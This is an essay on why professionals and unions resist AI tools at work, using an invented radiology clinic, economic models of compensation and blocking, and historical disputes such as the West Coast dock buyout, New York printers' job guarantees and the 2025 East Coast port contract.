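# Professional resistance and the adoption of AI products

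## Who decides whether an AI tool is used at work?

Professional resistance to AI is opposition, open or quiet, from people who earn their living by work that an AI product could do. It affects which products succeed because these people often help decide what their organisation adopts. Hospitals ask radiologists to test software that reads scans, and law firms ask partners to approve software that drafts contracts. An occupation is the *threatened group* for a product that could do some or all of its paid work, though it is rarely the only party with a say in whether the product is adopted.

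### The roles in a purchase

Researchers who study how companies buy things call everyone in an organisation who is involved in a purchase the "buying center". According to *The Buying Center*, a classic marketing paper, the main roles stay constant across purchases while the people who fill them change. The textbook chapter *Business Buying Behaviour* lists six such roles (initiators, influencers, deciders, buyers, users and gatekeepers) and gives the example of professors on a textbook committee. The professors choose the books and teach from them, and the students usually pay.

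AI for professional work needs a slightly different list, because the law and the buyer's own staff both affect the decision. Suppose a clinic is considering software to draft reports on medical scans.

| Role | What the person or body does | Who holds it at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| User | Works with the tool day to day | The radiologists |
| Buyer | Chooses the product and signs the contract | The two radiologists who own the clinic |
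| Payer | Bears the cost | The owners, out of fees from insurers |
| Regulator | Permits or forbids the product or the use | The medical-device agency and the state medical board |
| Liable person | Answers in law for a mistake | Whichever radiologist signs the report |
| Threatened group | Earns a living from the work | The radiologists and the typist |

Four radiologists work there, and Dr. Lind is one of the two owners. She holds five of the six roles: she would use the software, vote on buying it, pay for half of it and sign the reports it drafts, and she makes her living reading scans.

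If the drafts cut the time per scan by a quarter, three radiologists could do the reading that four do today, or all four could read a third more scans if other doctors send that many. Dr. Lind, as an owner, stands to gain either way. An employed colleague with the same licence and the same exposure to lawsuits has no share in the saving, and could lose their job if the clinic keeps only three radiologists. The typist who turns dictation into finished reports has no vote and is in a worse position, because the software would do nearly all of the typist's work but only part of the radiologists'.

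If the owners ask Dr. Lind to run a trial of the software, she also becomes a gatekeeper. Sales writing uses that word narrowly. Phillips (2006), in a column for the coatings trade, applied it to people, such as secretaries and receptionists, who can keep sellers away from decision-makers. A wider meaning is more useful for AI products. A *gatekeeper* is anyone whose approval, cooperation or honest report a product needs before an organisation will adopt it. An *incumbent* is a person or group that holds the work, the income or the authority before the new product arrives. The radiologists are incumbents. A manager who chose the clinic's present reporting system is also an incumbent, because replacing it would cause that manager to lose some standing, even though the new software does none of the manager's work.

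In a large hospital system, different people hold these roles and want different things. Chief medical officers, chief nursing officers and other clinical leaders told Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, that spending on AI was running ahead of strategic discipline. Payers matter even when they never see the product. In *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI* (Bruce, 2026), five hospital leaders explained why AI purchases face a much higher bar as 2027 cuts approach for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some employers have also brought users into the decision. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) describes workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic who influence both what their employers invest in and how the tools work. These trade-press interviews are good evidence of who takes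 part in the decisions, but poor evidence of how often each group gets what it wants.

### Automation, augmentation and displacement

*Automation* means that a machine does a task instead of a person, while *augmentation* means that it helps a person who still does the task and is responsible for it. The difference depends largely on whether the person checks the machine's work. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the management scholar Ethan Mollick that separates tasks people do themselves, tasks they delegate to the machine and check carefully, and tasks they hand over without checking.

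A product can move along that scale with no change to its software. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot runs under physician oversight, with three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A tool like this augments doctors if they must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. If doctors only checked a sample afterwards, the same tool would automate most of the prescribing.

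The choice of words can be a bargaining position. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence" and stresses that the technology should assist people, not replace them. Lux Capital's *professional perogatives*, an investor's essay, quotes that policy as evidence that the professions have mostly opposed automation. The investor also has a stake, since venture funds make money when new products sell.

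*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours, fees or tasks because a machine does the work. It does not require full automation. Dr. Lind's software only augments human work, but a colleague could still lose a job if the number of scans stays flat. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives a starker hypothetical. If software closes a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer can catch the remaining errors of fifty such systems, the employer has little reason to keep the bookkeepers for the other 20% of the work. The figures are assumptions, not measurements, and the paper also expects new jobs in supervising the machines. Still, the example shows why "a human will always check it" reassures the person who keeps the checking job more than it reassures everyone else.

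By late 2026, displacement is a real possibility across office work because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) can now compete for some of it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, with important gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test made of real freelance projects, where the share that the best agent completed at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under a year. Newer models have come out since.

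Whole jobs are harder for AI models than well-defined tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Scores on ready-made tests can be higher. The best result in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike real jobs, which is a reason to discount the scores.

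In the near term, it seems more likely that people will lose tasks one at a time. In an earlier round of the Epoch tests, the best models met 65% of the requirements, and a human who handed in such work would have had to redo it. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) dropped one basic charting task from the test because a model now usually gets it right the first time. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work.

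### What professions, unions and unorganised workers can do

A threatened group's power depends heavily on how it is organised. A licensed profession has the strongest position if it has a secure *jurisdiction*, meaning a recognised claim to be the group that may do a kind of work. Faulconbridge and colleagues explain that the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who introduced the term, tied jurisdiction to expertise in diagnosing a client's problem, reasoning about it and treating it. Earlier software mostly retrieved or sorted information for the professional. Generative AI appears able to interpret and advise as well, which brings it much closer to the expertise that supports the profession's claim.

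For doctors, lawyers and some other professions, the law backs that claim. Only licensed people may do the reserved work, and a board usually made up mostly of members of the profession sets standards and disciplines offenders. Liability adds to the profession's control. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice*, an article in a Canadian law journal, points out that legal rules govern the advice a professional gives a client, but no equivalent rules exist for advice from an AI. As long as that gap remains, a cautious buyer will want a licensed person to sign off on the advice, and that person can refuse. Many professionals also own their firms. Partnerships tend to give their members more influence over decisions than a corporate hierarchy would, and Faulconbridge and colleagues link this to the firms' small need for outside capital, which has left them with few outside investors to please.

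States grant professional licences and can make exceptions to them, as Utah did for prescriptions. State and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). A chatbot from the company Doctronic then began renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The state's medical board wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), but the board's expertise and formal standing did not give it a veto. Three months later, the programme had grown to include pilots from four companies, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*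 (Bruce, 2026).

Clients can also bypass a profession. *The system of professions*, an essay that applies Abbott's ideas to library and information work, observes that Google took over large parts of information retrieval, which had been librarians' work. People searched for themselves, so Google did not need librarians to approve a purchase. Similarly, a person who puts a legal question to a chatbot at home bypasses the law firm's technology committee.

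A unionised workforce has a different kind of power, which rests on its contract and its ability to strike. In the United States an employer must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, and the union can use those talks to seek limits on an AI tool or protection for the people it affects. The resulting contract binds only the employers that signed it, and only while it runs. A medical licensing law covers both a hospital and the clinic across the street, but a union of hospital typists may win a guarantee against layoffs at the hospital and still be unable to stop the clinic from buying the software.

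Employees with neither a licence nor a union have the least formal power, and they make up most of the US private-sector workforce. US law protects many of them when they act together, for instance by signing a joint letter about working conditions, but their employer has no duty to bargain with them. They can complain or leave, and their employer depends on their cooperation because they know how the job really works and control much of how they do it.

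Many people belong to more than one group. Nurses hold licences and often belong to unions. A self-employed radiologist has a licence but generally no right to bargain over fees jointly with other self-employed radiologists, because US competition law can treat that as price-fixing.

### The forms resistance takes

Open opposition includes strikes, lobbying and lawsuits. In the invented clinic's case, a radiologists' association might press for a law that requires a doctor to read every scan in full. Because this opposition is public, the employer and the vendor know about it and can answer or negotiate. It is also hard on the opponents, since strikers lose pay and lawsuits take years.

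Gatekeeping happens during approval, testing and procurement. Dr. Lind could set the pass mark for the trial, choose the scans, write up the results or ask for another six months of data. These are all normal steps in buying medical software carefully, so gatekeeping is hard to tell apart from diligence, sometimes even for the gatekeeper. A vendor will hear a technical reason for the delay, and the reason may be sound.

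Quiet non-use begins after the purchase. A radiologist can ignore an AI tool's draft reports, override them or practise *symbolic adoption*, which means appearing to accept a tool while not using it in the work. Someone who opens each draft, deletes it and dictates the report from scratch will appear in the vendor's statistics as an active user. This form of resistance needs no licence, union or committee seat, so it is probably the one most open to unorganised employees. It is also the hardest to measure, because the same keystrokes can come from a radiologist who never gave the software a chance or from one who is doing the job properly and has caught a fracture the draft missed.

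Resistance to a tool does not show whether it is good or bad. People may object because it makes dangerous mistakes, because it works well enough to cost them income, or for both reasons. Some refusals also come from people whose own jobs are mostly not at stake. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), hospital technology chiefs, including those at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, describe uses of AI that they still reject. Enthusiasm is also weak evidence of a tool's quality. Dr. Lind's co-owner might be happy with mediocre drafts if they save the clinic a salary.

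## Why would professionals oppose a tool that works?

Suppose the software at Dr. Lind's clinic writes accurate draft reports and saves time. The radiologists might still oppose it because they could lose income, standing or control over their field. They might also have to answer for the software's mistakes, or doubt that it works as well as the trial suggested. Any of these motives could lead to the same behaviour, such as a request for another six months of data, but who resists most, and what would change their minds, should depend on the motive.

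| Motive | Who should resist most | What should weaken the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | People who earn far more from the task than they could elsewhere | A share of the savings, or a pay guarantee |
| Lost status or identity | People who take most pride in the skill, even on a fixed salary | A role that still uses the skill and earns respect |
| Lost jurisdiction | Professions whose clients or neighbouring occupations could use the tool without them | Rules that keep the tool in the profession's hands |
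| Liability for errors | Whoever signs the result, especially if checking it is hard | A vendor or employer that accepts legal responsibility |
| Concern for quality | People who see the errors, including those with no job at stake | Good evidence that the tool is accurate |

The threat of lost income is a weaker reason to oppose a tool when people have other good work to go to. Scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s, but not for long. The economic historian Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, attributes their brief resistance to the press's vast benefits and to the jobs that scribes could presumably find as clerks.

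Professionals may oppose a tool that threatens their status or identity even when their pay stays the same. Faulconbridge and colleagues note in a 2026 article on generative AI that professionals show their expertise by mastering particular tasks, and that apprenticeships build people's identities around learning those tasks. A salaried radiologist might therefore mind losing the difficult scans more than the easy ones.

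Jurisdiction concerns the profession as a whole. Andrew Abbott set out his theory of it in a 1988 book on the history of professions in England, France and America. He treated the professions as one system in which groups compete for work. He counted an occupation as a profession only if it has abstract knowledge that it can apply to new problems and use to claim new kinds of work. The essay *The system of professions* describes how psychotherapists took over work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants negotiated a way to coexist.

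A new tool can reopen these settlements by letting another group do the work. Pharmacists, for example, dispense drugs, while their assistants handle stock and delivery under their direction. If software could check prescriptions reliably, pharmacists might welcome using it themselves but oppose a rule that let assistants use it unsupervised. Jurisdiction would explain that pattern better than income or quality does, provided the software makes no more mistakes when assistants use it.

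Liability weighs most on people who cannot see how a tool reached its answer. Faulconbridge and colleagues point out that an accountant who uses machine learning in an audit can see which transactions the software marked as suspicious, but not why it marked them or which others it nearly marked. A proper check might take as long as doing the work by hand, but an accountant who skips it may be held responsible for whatever the software missed.

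Concern for quality is often reasonable because most new ideas fail. Mokyr compares inventions to mutations in this respect, and adds that nobody can identify the good ones until someone has tried them. Professionals therefore often have to take a position on a tool before anyone knows whether it works. *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997) suggests that some industries could have used more resistance. For example, constant redesign in the US aircraft industry after the First World War probably delayed a standard, mass-produced plane that would have made flying cheaper.

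### A deal that would leave both sides better off

Suppose five practitioners in one region together do a task 1,000 times a year for $400 each time, and a tool can do it equally well for $100. In the time each case took, the practitioners could earn $200 from other work. The payers, perhaps patients or insurers, would save $300,000 a year. The practitioners would lose $400,000 in fees and earn $200,000 from the other work, leaving them $200,000 worse off. This loss is their *rent*, the part of their pay above what they could earn in the same time from their next best option.

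| | Payers spend | Practitioners earn |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Tool, no compensation | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Tool, with $250,000 a year in compensation | $350,000 | $450,000 |

If the payers hand over $250,000 a year, each side ends up $50,000 ahead. Any payment between $200,000 and $300,000 would leave everyone better off than before.

The $100,000 to share exists because the practitioners' freed time is worth $200 a case elsewhere, while the tool costs only $100. If that time were worth just $50 a case, the practitioners would lose $350,000, more than the payers would gain, so no payment could satisfy both. One additional mistake in every 200 cases, at an average cost of $20,000, would also use up the surplus by adding $100,000 a year in costs. A dispute about a small difference in accuracy may therefore be about whether the tool is worth adopting at all.

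### Why the deal often fails

If patients pay for the procedure themselves and each needs it once, each saves $300, while each practitioner loses $40,000 a year. A patient has little reason to spend a day at a licensing hearing to save $300, and would get the lower price anyway if other patients went. The practitioners have a much stronger reason to attend, and they are easier to organise because there are only five of them.

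The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of economic decline on this imbalance. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that groups such as trade associations and unions protect their members' incomes at the expense of growth, partly by slowing new technology. Stable countries accumulate more of these groups over time. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021), an economics blog's summary of the book, adds that these groups decide more slowly than their individual members because they have many issues to settle and many parties bargaining over them. A professional association might therefore take years to accept an offer that most of its members would accept at once.

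A deal is easier when one insurer or employer pays for all 1,000 cases, since it keeps the whole saving and can negotiate for itself. Organised dockworkers and printers negotiated their buyouts with employers who stood to save a lot.

Even then, the practitioners have to believe that the money will keep coming. After three years they may have sold their equipment and lost some of their skill, and the payers will no longer need their cooperation. A promise of $250,000 a year is worth much less if the payers can stop then. A single payment in advance solves this problem, but then the payers bear the risk that the tool works less well than expected. The same distrust can lead workers to withhold what they know from a system that may replace them.

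Money may also fail to replace what people value in their work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which Google DeepMind supported, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary to leave.

Surprisingly, workers who cared most about status would leave their jobs for the least money, typically 60% of their salary, compared with 70% for those who worked mainly for pay and 80% for those who valued the work for its own sake. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, the gaps were only a few percentage points, but the status group's figure was still the lowest. People seem to want more money to give up a sense of purpose than to give up status. More than half of the status-driven group said they would go on to start a business, look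 for another job or do similar work, so they may have expected to win recognition elsewhere. But the question was hypothetical and asked about leaving by choice, so a surgeon who loses a speciality to a machine may feel differently about losing status.

### When a group has the power to block

A threatened group also needs a way to stop the tool. If firms were free to choose, they would adopt the cheaper method and the practitioners could only complain. Mokyr argues that few economies have ever left the choice entirely to competing firms. Some institution outside the market, such as a guild or a licensing office, usually had to approve a new technique first.

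Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, modelled the approval of new technology as a vote. People in their model work for three periods, and must spend two of them working with one technology before they can manage others who use it. Managers in the old technology earn more when more young people work under them. They and the mid-career people about to join them therefore tend to vote for a tax so high that nobody can adopt anything newer. The young vote for growth because they have no skills to protect. Whether the economy grows or stagnates depends mostly on how many mid-career people have skills in the old technology. Krusell and Rios-Rull assume that the government cannot promise to compensate anyone, and they acknowledge that the results might change if it could.

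In *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, Krusell and Ríos-Rull (1996) found a long cycle in which the innovators of one period become the incumbents who ban the next technology, and innovation resumes only as they leave the economy. Mokyr describes a similar pattern in printing. After the press displaced the scribes, the printers' own guilds froze printing technology until the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1772 the master printers of Basel legally restrained a man from building a heavier press with metal parts.

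In *Monopoly Rights*, Prescott and Parente (1999) estimated what such blocking might cost a poor country. In their model, the suppliers of some input, such as skilled labour, hold a monopoly over every firm that uses a given production process. Ending these monopolies could roughly triple output with no more inputs. The figure assumes that every industry works this way, so it can't be used to estimate what one profession costs a rich country. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Monopoly is as monopoly does*, the economist James Schmitz argues that lawyers, doctors, unions and professional bodies should be treated as monopolies too. But a licence can also keep incompetent people out, a benefit that a model of pure monopoly omits.

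Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, saw a puzzle in these accounts. A group strong enough to ban a technology should usually be strong enough to tax it, and a tax might pay better. The five practitioners could let the tool in and charge a levy of $250 a case. Payers would still save $50 a case, and the practitioners would earn more than they do now. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is that a new technology can also cost a group the power that it needs to collect the tax. In their model, an incumbent monopolist who holds political power will block a rival's better technology if

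(q − s)T + Π − sR > C

Here q is the chance that the incumbent keeps power if it blocks, and s is the chance if it does not. T is the other income that comes with power, Π is the profit from the old technology, R is the most the incumbent could raise by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

In the practitioners' case, Π is their $200,000 rent and R is the $250,000 levy, with T and C left out for simplicity. If they are certain to keep their authority (s = 1), the levy is worth more than the rent, so they let the tool in. If they see only a 60% chance of keeping it, the levy is worth $150,000 on average, so they block the tool. The levy and the rent are worth the same when that chance is 80%. A small doubt about their future authority can therefore matter more than a large difference in what the tool saves.

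Acemoglu and Robinson apply the idea to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and the German states 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners stood to lose economically from industrialisation in all four places, but on this account they blocked it only in Russia and Austria-Hungary, where it also threatened their hold on the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reasons for the difference speculative. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), which presents a later version of the theory, concludes that elites are unlikely to block change if they are very secure or face strong political competition. The elites likely to block it are those who face little competition but have reason to fear losing power.

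Applying this to professions requires some caution because a licensing board is very different from a monarchy. It would suggest that professions fight hardest against tools that set a precedent for bypassing them, even when little money is involved. The Utah medical board's objection to prescription renewals without a doctor fits that prediction, but a board that cared only about patient safety might also have objected.

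### How English lawyers and accountants responded

Professionals can also protect their position without blocking new tools. *How Professionals Adapt to Artificial Intelligence* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2023) studied mid-sized law and accounting firms in England, with revenues of £25 million to £250 million, between 2018 and 2020. It drew on 876 articles and reports, 34 exploratory interviews, and later, more in-depth interviews with professionals in firms that were adopting AI. The tools of the time mainly searched and sorted. Kira, for example, found potentially problematic clauses in contracts, and InFlo analysed the transactions in an audit.

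The lawyers and accountants initially defended their work, but they gave up part of it with little resistance. They came to describe the first read through documents and data as a job for a machine. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer," said one law firm's innovation manager. They also placed more emphasis on the claim that judgement and advice need a qualified person.

They then used the tools to claim new work. Accountants who could now examine every transaction instead of only a sample could advise clients on how to run their accounts departments. One law firm analysed the pattern of a client's employment disputes and sold the client training for its managers to prevent more.

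In return, the professionals had to share some of their authority. They needed technologists to run the systems, and began taking them to client meetings once closed to anyone without the right qualification. Senior partners also changed, or were changing, the rules so that technologists could become partners or at least have a say in partners' decisions. Managers without a legal qualification could then ask a lawyer why a case had departed from the usual procedure. These changes usually needed a vote of the partners and were somewhat controversial, but most passed because the partners benefited from what the technologists made possible.

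Abbott's theory explains this better than lost income alone, which would have predicted more of a fight over the document review. The two professions gave up work they could describe as routine and used their expertise to claim something more valuable. But much of the work they gave up had belonged to junior staff. The exploratory interviews were with partners, technology staff, and operations or innovation officers, so they show what a firm's leaders would accept but offer little evidence of how trainees felt. Faulconbridge and colleagues also warn that firms with a different culture or leadership might only defend their existing work, and that the pattern may not hold for doctors or for occupations without protected boundaries.

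The study also predates the spread of generative AI. At the time, a managing partner could dismiss the tools because "they don't provide legal advice". That is harder to say of current models, so lawyers now have to defend their judgement directly, and they have less routine work left to give up to the tools.

### Where the theory predicts badly

The size of a group's loss is a poor guide to whether it can stop a machine. British handloom weavers were perhaps as badly threatened as any group in history, and they rioted in the 1820s, but they failed to slow the power loom. At about the same time, farm labourers in the "Captain Swing" riots did slow the spread of threshing machines. Mokyr cites the weavers as a case where the losers were more scattered than the winners, which fits Olson's theory. The labourers' success is harder to explain, because they lived in scattered villages and had almost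 no political power. Neither Olson's theory nor Acemoglu and Robinson's would have predicted it.

Mokyr adds other conditions that help resistance, including close social networks, experience of acting together and a government with a stake in the old methods. These conditions make the history easier to understand, but there are so many that one of them can probably explain any outcome after the fact, which makes the theory harder to test.

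Age is another weak point. In Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, the young welcome new technology because they have not yet invested in the old one. But a radiologist who has just finished training has invested a great deal and earned little from it. In the English firms, AI took over tasks that juniors used to do, while the partners kept the clients and the profits. Any theory that gives a whole occupation a single interest will miss that an older professional who owns the business can gain from a tool that hurts a younger one, as Dr. Lind would.

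Some people with little to lose also resist, such as the hospital technology chiefs who reject certain uses of AI. Others may not resist even though they have a lot to lose. Jacobs found that workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less money to leave it. The survey cannot show which belief came first, but people who expect to lose a job anyway may become less attached to it.

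## How did earlier disputes over automation end?

Earlier disputes over automation ended on different terms. Some ended in a buyout, in which the employer pays workers for the freedom to use machines. Others ended in an attrition guarantee, a promise to cut jobs only as people leave or retire, not through layoffs. Others ended in a ban, which keeps certain machines out, usually until a contract expires. Some groups of workers got none of these, because they lost the fight or because the employer never needed their consent.

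### A buyout on the West Coast docks

In the 1950s, work rules on US West Coast docks limited the size of each load and set the number of people in each gang. The rules left employers little to gain from machines, and the dockworkers' union could defend the rules by stopping work. But the union's leaders had few allies in government or in other unions. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, they concluded that they could not hold off new methods indefinitely. They negotiated with the employers from 1958 to 1960.

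The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring people they did not need. If the two sides disagreed about how many people a new method required, the employer's number applied while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. In return, employers would add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund would pay for benefits such as early retirement and guarantee dockworkers and clerks a minimum number of paid hours a week.

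Much of the risk stayed with the workers. The guarantee covered hours lost to new methods, but not to a fall in trade. If the fund ran short, every benefit would shrink in proportion. A strike that broke the agreement could also cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, which was one day's share of the annual payment. The union therefore had a financial reason to keep its members working alongside the machines.

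FoundSF estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the contract, which ran to 1966. The fund equaled about 15% of that, although the dockworkers also won higher wages and better pensions. After both sides ratified the agreement, the employers faced little further delay.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, reviewed the results in 1979. In a passage quoted by Air Freight News, he reported that membership had declined, but earnings had risen and "no one has been laid off". That is true only of some dockworkers, because the guarantees covered those who were fully registered in 1960. "B" men, who were partially registered and second in line for work, ended up unemployed along with casual workers, according to the Wikipedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*.

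Despite the buyout, the dockworkers began a long strike in 1971 in which job security and the right to handle containers were major issues. Since 2008 their contract has allowed employers to automate whole terminals, again in return for better benefits. In *PMA-ILWU Contract*, the employers' association cites a study in which the union's paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But if the automated terminals took cargo from their neighbours, hours could have grown more there even if automation reduced total work.

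### Lifetime jobs for New York's printers

New York's newspaper printers started from an even stronger position, because a newspaper that misses a day loses that day's sales. In December 1962 their union, led by Bertram Powers, walked out at four papers, and the other publishers locked their workers out. The stoppage lasted 114 days (6sqft, *How two 1960s strikes shaped NYC's newspaper culture forever*).

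The New York Times first aimed to set type by computer in 1964. A year later, the city's publishers gave up their right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. The New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer in the 1960s, but the union demanded half of the savings in wages, and the Post, short of money, got rid of the machine, as Time's *Unions* reported at the time. The dockworkers' fund had taken a much smaller share of the savings, and their employers were able to use the machines.

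By 1974 the printers were losing their bargaining power. They struck the Daily News in May and discovered that it could print two million papers a day without them, according to History of Information. Two months later, Powers still won a contract that effectively guaranteed jobs to 1,785 employees and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the Times. The contract also allowed the Times and the Daily News to automate fully. The members approved the eleven-year deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*.

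One likely reason the publishers offered so much to a union that had just lost much of its leverage is that the promise became cheaper every year, because they did not have to replace printers who retired or died. In the meantime, they could plan the change without the threat of another long strike.

The Times set its last issue on the old Linotype machines on 2 July 1978, fourteen years after it first hoped to change over. The dispute with the union clearly caused some of this delay, because the paper had to give up a computer it was already trying to install. But the union did not cause all of it. Typesetting computers were much less capable in 1964 than in 1974, and the conversion still took four years after the printers agreed to it.

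The printers who held guarantees did well, but their trade offered few jobs to those who came after them. Joshua Freeman's chapter *A Useful and Remunerative Job* covers five groups of New York workers, including the printers and dockworkers. He concludes that unions had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations.

Employers may also offer to buy out workers who have lifetime job guarantees instead of waiting for them to leave. Newspapers in Detroit had given their printers such guarantees. Some years after a bitter strike there in the 1990s, about 90 of those printers could retire early with a lump sum of $70,000 each, according to the communications workers' union CWA. If all of them had accepted, the lump sums would have cost about $6.3 million.

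### The railway firemen

Firemen tended the fire on steam locomotives, and they continued to ride in diesel locomotives, which had no fire. The US railways argued that the head brakeman, who also rode in the cab, could give the driver any other help. The unions replied that firemen kept trains safe by watching the left side of the track. The unions had jobs to protect, but a second lookout could also prevent accidents.

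The dispute over firemen on diesel locomotives went on for decades. In late 1947 a union distributed strike ballots after the Pennsylvania Railroad ran three diesel yard engines without firemen, and the case reached a federal board the next year, as Presidential Emergency Board 61's *PEB 061 Report* records. In the early 1960s a presidential commission studied the question for thirteen months. It found firemen unnecessary on everything except passenger trains, and proposed to remove most of the jobs through attrition, with benefits for junior firemen who would lose their jobs sooner. The railways agreed to negotiate on that basis, but the unions refused and a national strike loomed, as The Harvard Crimson (1963) described.

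Congress then sent the dispute to binding arbitration under a law of 28 August 1963, and the arbitrators issued their award on 26 November, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). They ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", Time reported. About a tenth of the posts would stay, and the railways could cut the rest, mainly as people left.

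These terms were much like those the unions had turned down. Their refusal had brought months of delay, on top of the many years since the first complaints, but it did not save the job. The award ran for only two years, after which the dispute returned to the courts and to bargaining. Around 1970 another federal panel, Presidential Emergency Board 177, was still working on it. The board complained in its *PEB 177 Report* that the history was so long and the arguments so familiar that there was no point in repeating them to the president. The two sides settled in 1972.

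### Limits on automation at the East Coast ports

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In October 2024 they held their first coastwide strike since 1977. Estimates of the number of strikers range from 20,000, in Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, to 45,000, in Fortune (2025). The strikers returned to work after three days with a promised 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, but no agreement on automation.

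The hardest question concerned rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard and can do part of the job without a human operator. In an essay quoted by Recycling Today, a union leader argued that 95% of the cranes' work was already fully automated. The employers' association replied in a statement that the union wanted to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades (USMX, 2024). India Seatrade News reported that the association also pointed to a terminal that had nearly doubled its volume with such cranes and added union jobs. Both claims could be true, because a terminal can need fewer people per container but handle many more containers.

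The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second strike could begin, and nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved it, according to Fortune (2025). The contract, published by USMX, runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", as well as remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. It bars AI from taking over clerical work, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. Film and hospital unions have also sought limits on AI.

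Other new technology is allowed, but the employer must first negotiate with the local union. The process works as follows:

1. The employer gives written notice, and the local parties have 120 days to agree. A trial of the technology can run for up to 30 days during the talks.
2. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what is left.
3. If the committee also fails, the issues go to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the decision is binding.

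If every stage takes as long as the contract allows, the employer waits about seven months, plus the time needed for the hearing. The union can therefore delay most new machines but cannot veto them. That is much weaker than the "full protection against automation" that ILA president Harold Daggett announced.

The contract requires at least one operator per new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Without that rule, one person could run several cranes over a video link. The employers can still use the new cranes to pack more containers into the same space, but they save less on wages. Existing cranes can continue to operate as before.

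The contract also continues an older kind of *gain-sharing*, which gives the threatened group part of the money that a new technology saves or earns. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid a royalty on each ton of cargo in containers that the union's members do not pack or unpack, and part of that money goes to the dockworkers as extra pay. Labor Notes estimates that improved terms in the new contract could bring each worker at the busier ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. Unlike the West Coast fund, which was a fixed sum for a fixed period, the royalty rises with traffic and has lasted more than sixty years.

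The first big test of the limits came in Norfolk, Virginia, where the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025, claiming that new automated yard cranes had gone into service without the consultation that the contract requires. The authority is a state agency, and Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions, so a separate operating company employs the dockworkers and is covered by the contract. The authority argued that it did not have to recognise that company's contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 on largely technical grounds and left the union free to sue again (Chirls, 2026, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

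Six more of the cranes reached Norfolk in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). They are for a $650 million rebuilding project that, according to Virginia Business, the port expects to finish in mid-2027. It is too early to know whether the cranes will cost dockworkers any jobs. But the lawsuit shows that a limit on machines can be hard to enforce when the buyer did not sign the contract.

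### England's machine-breakers

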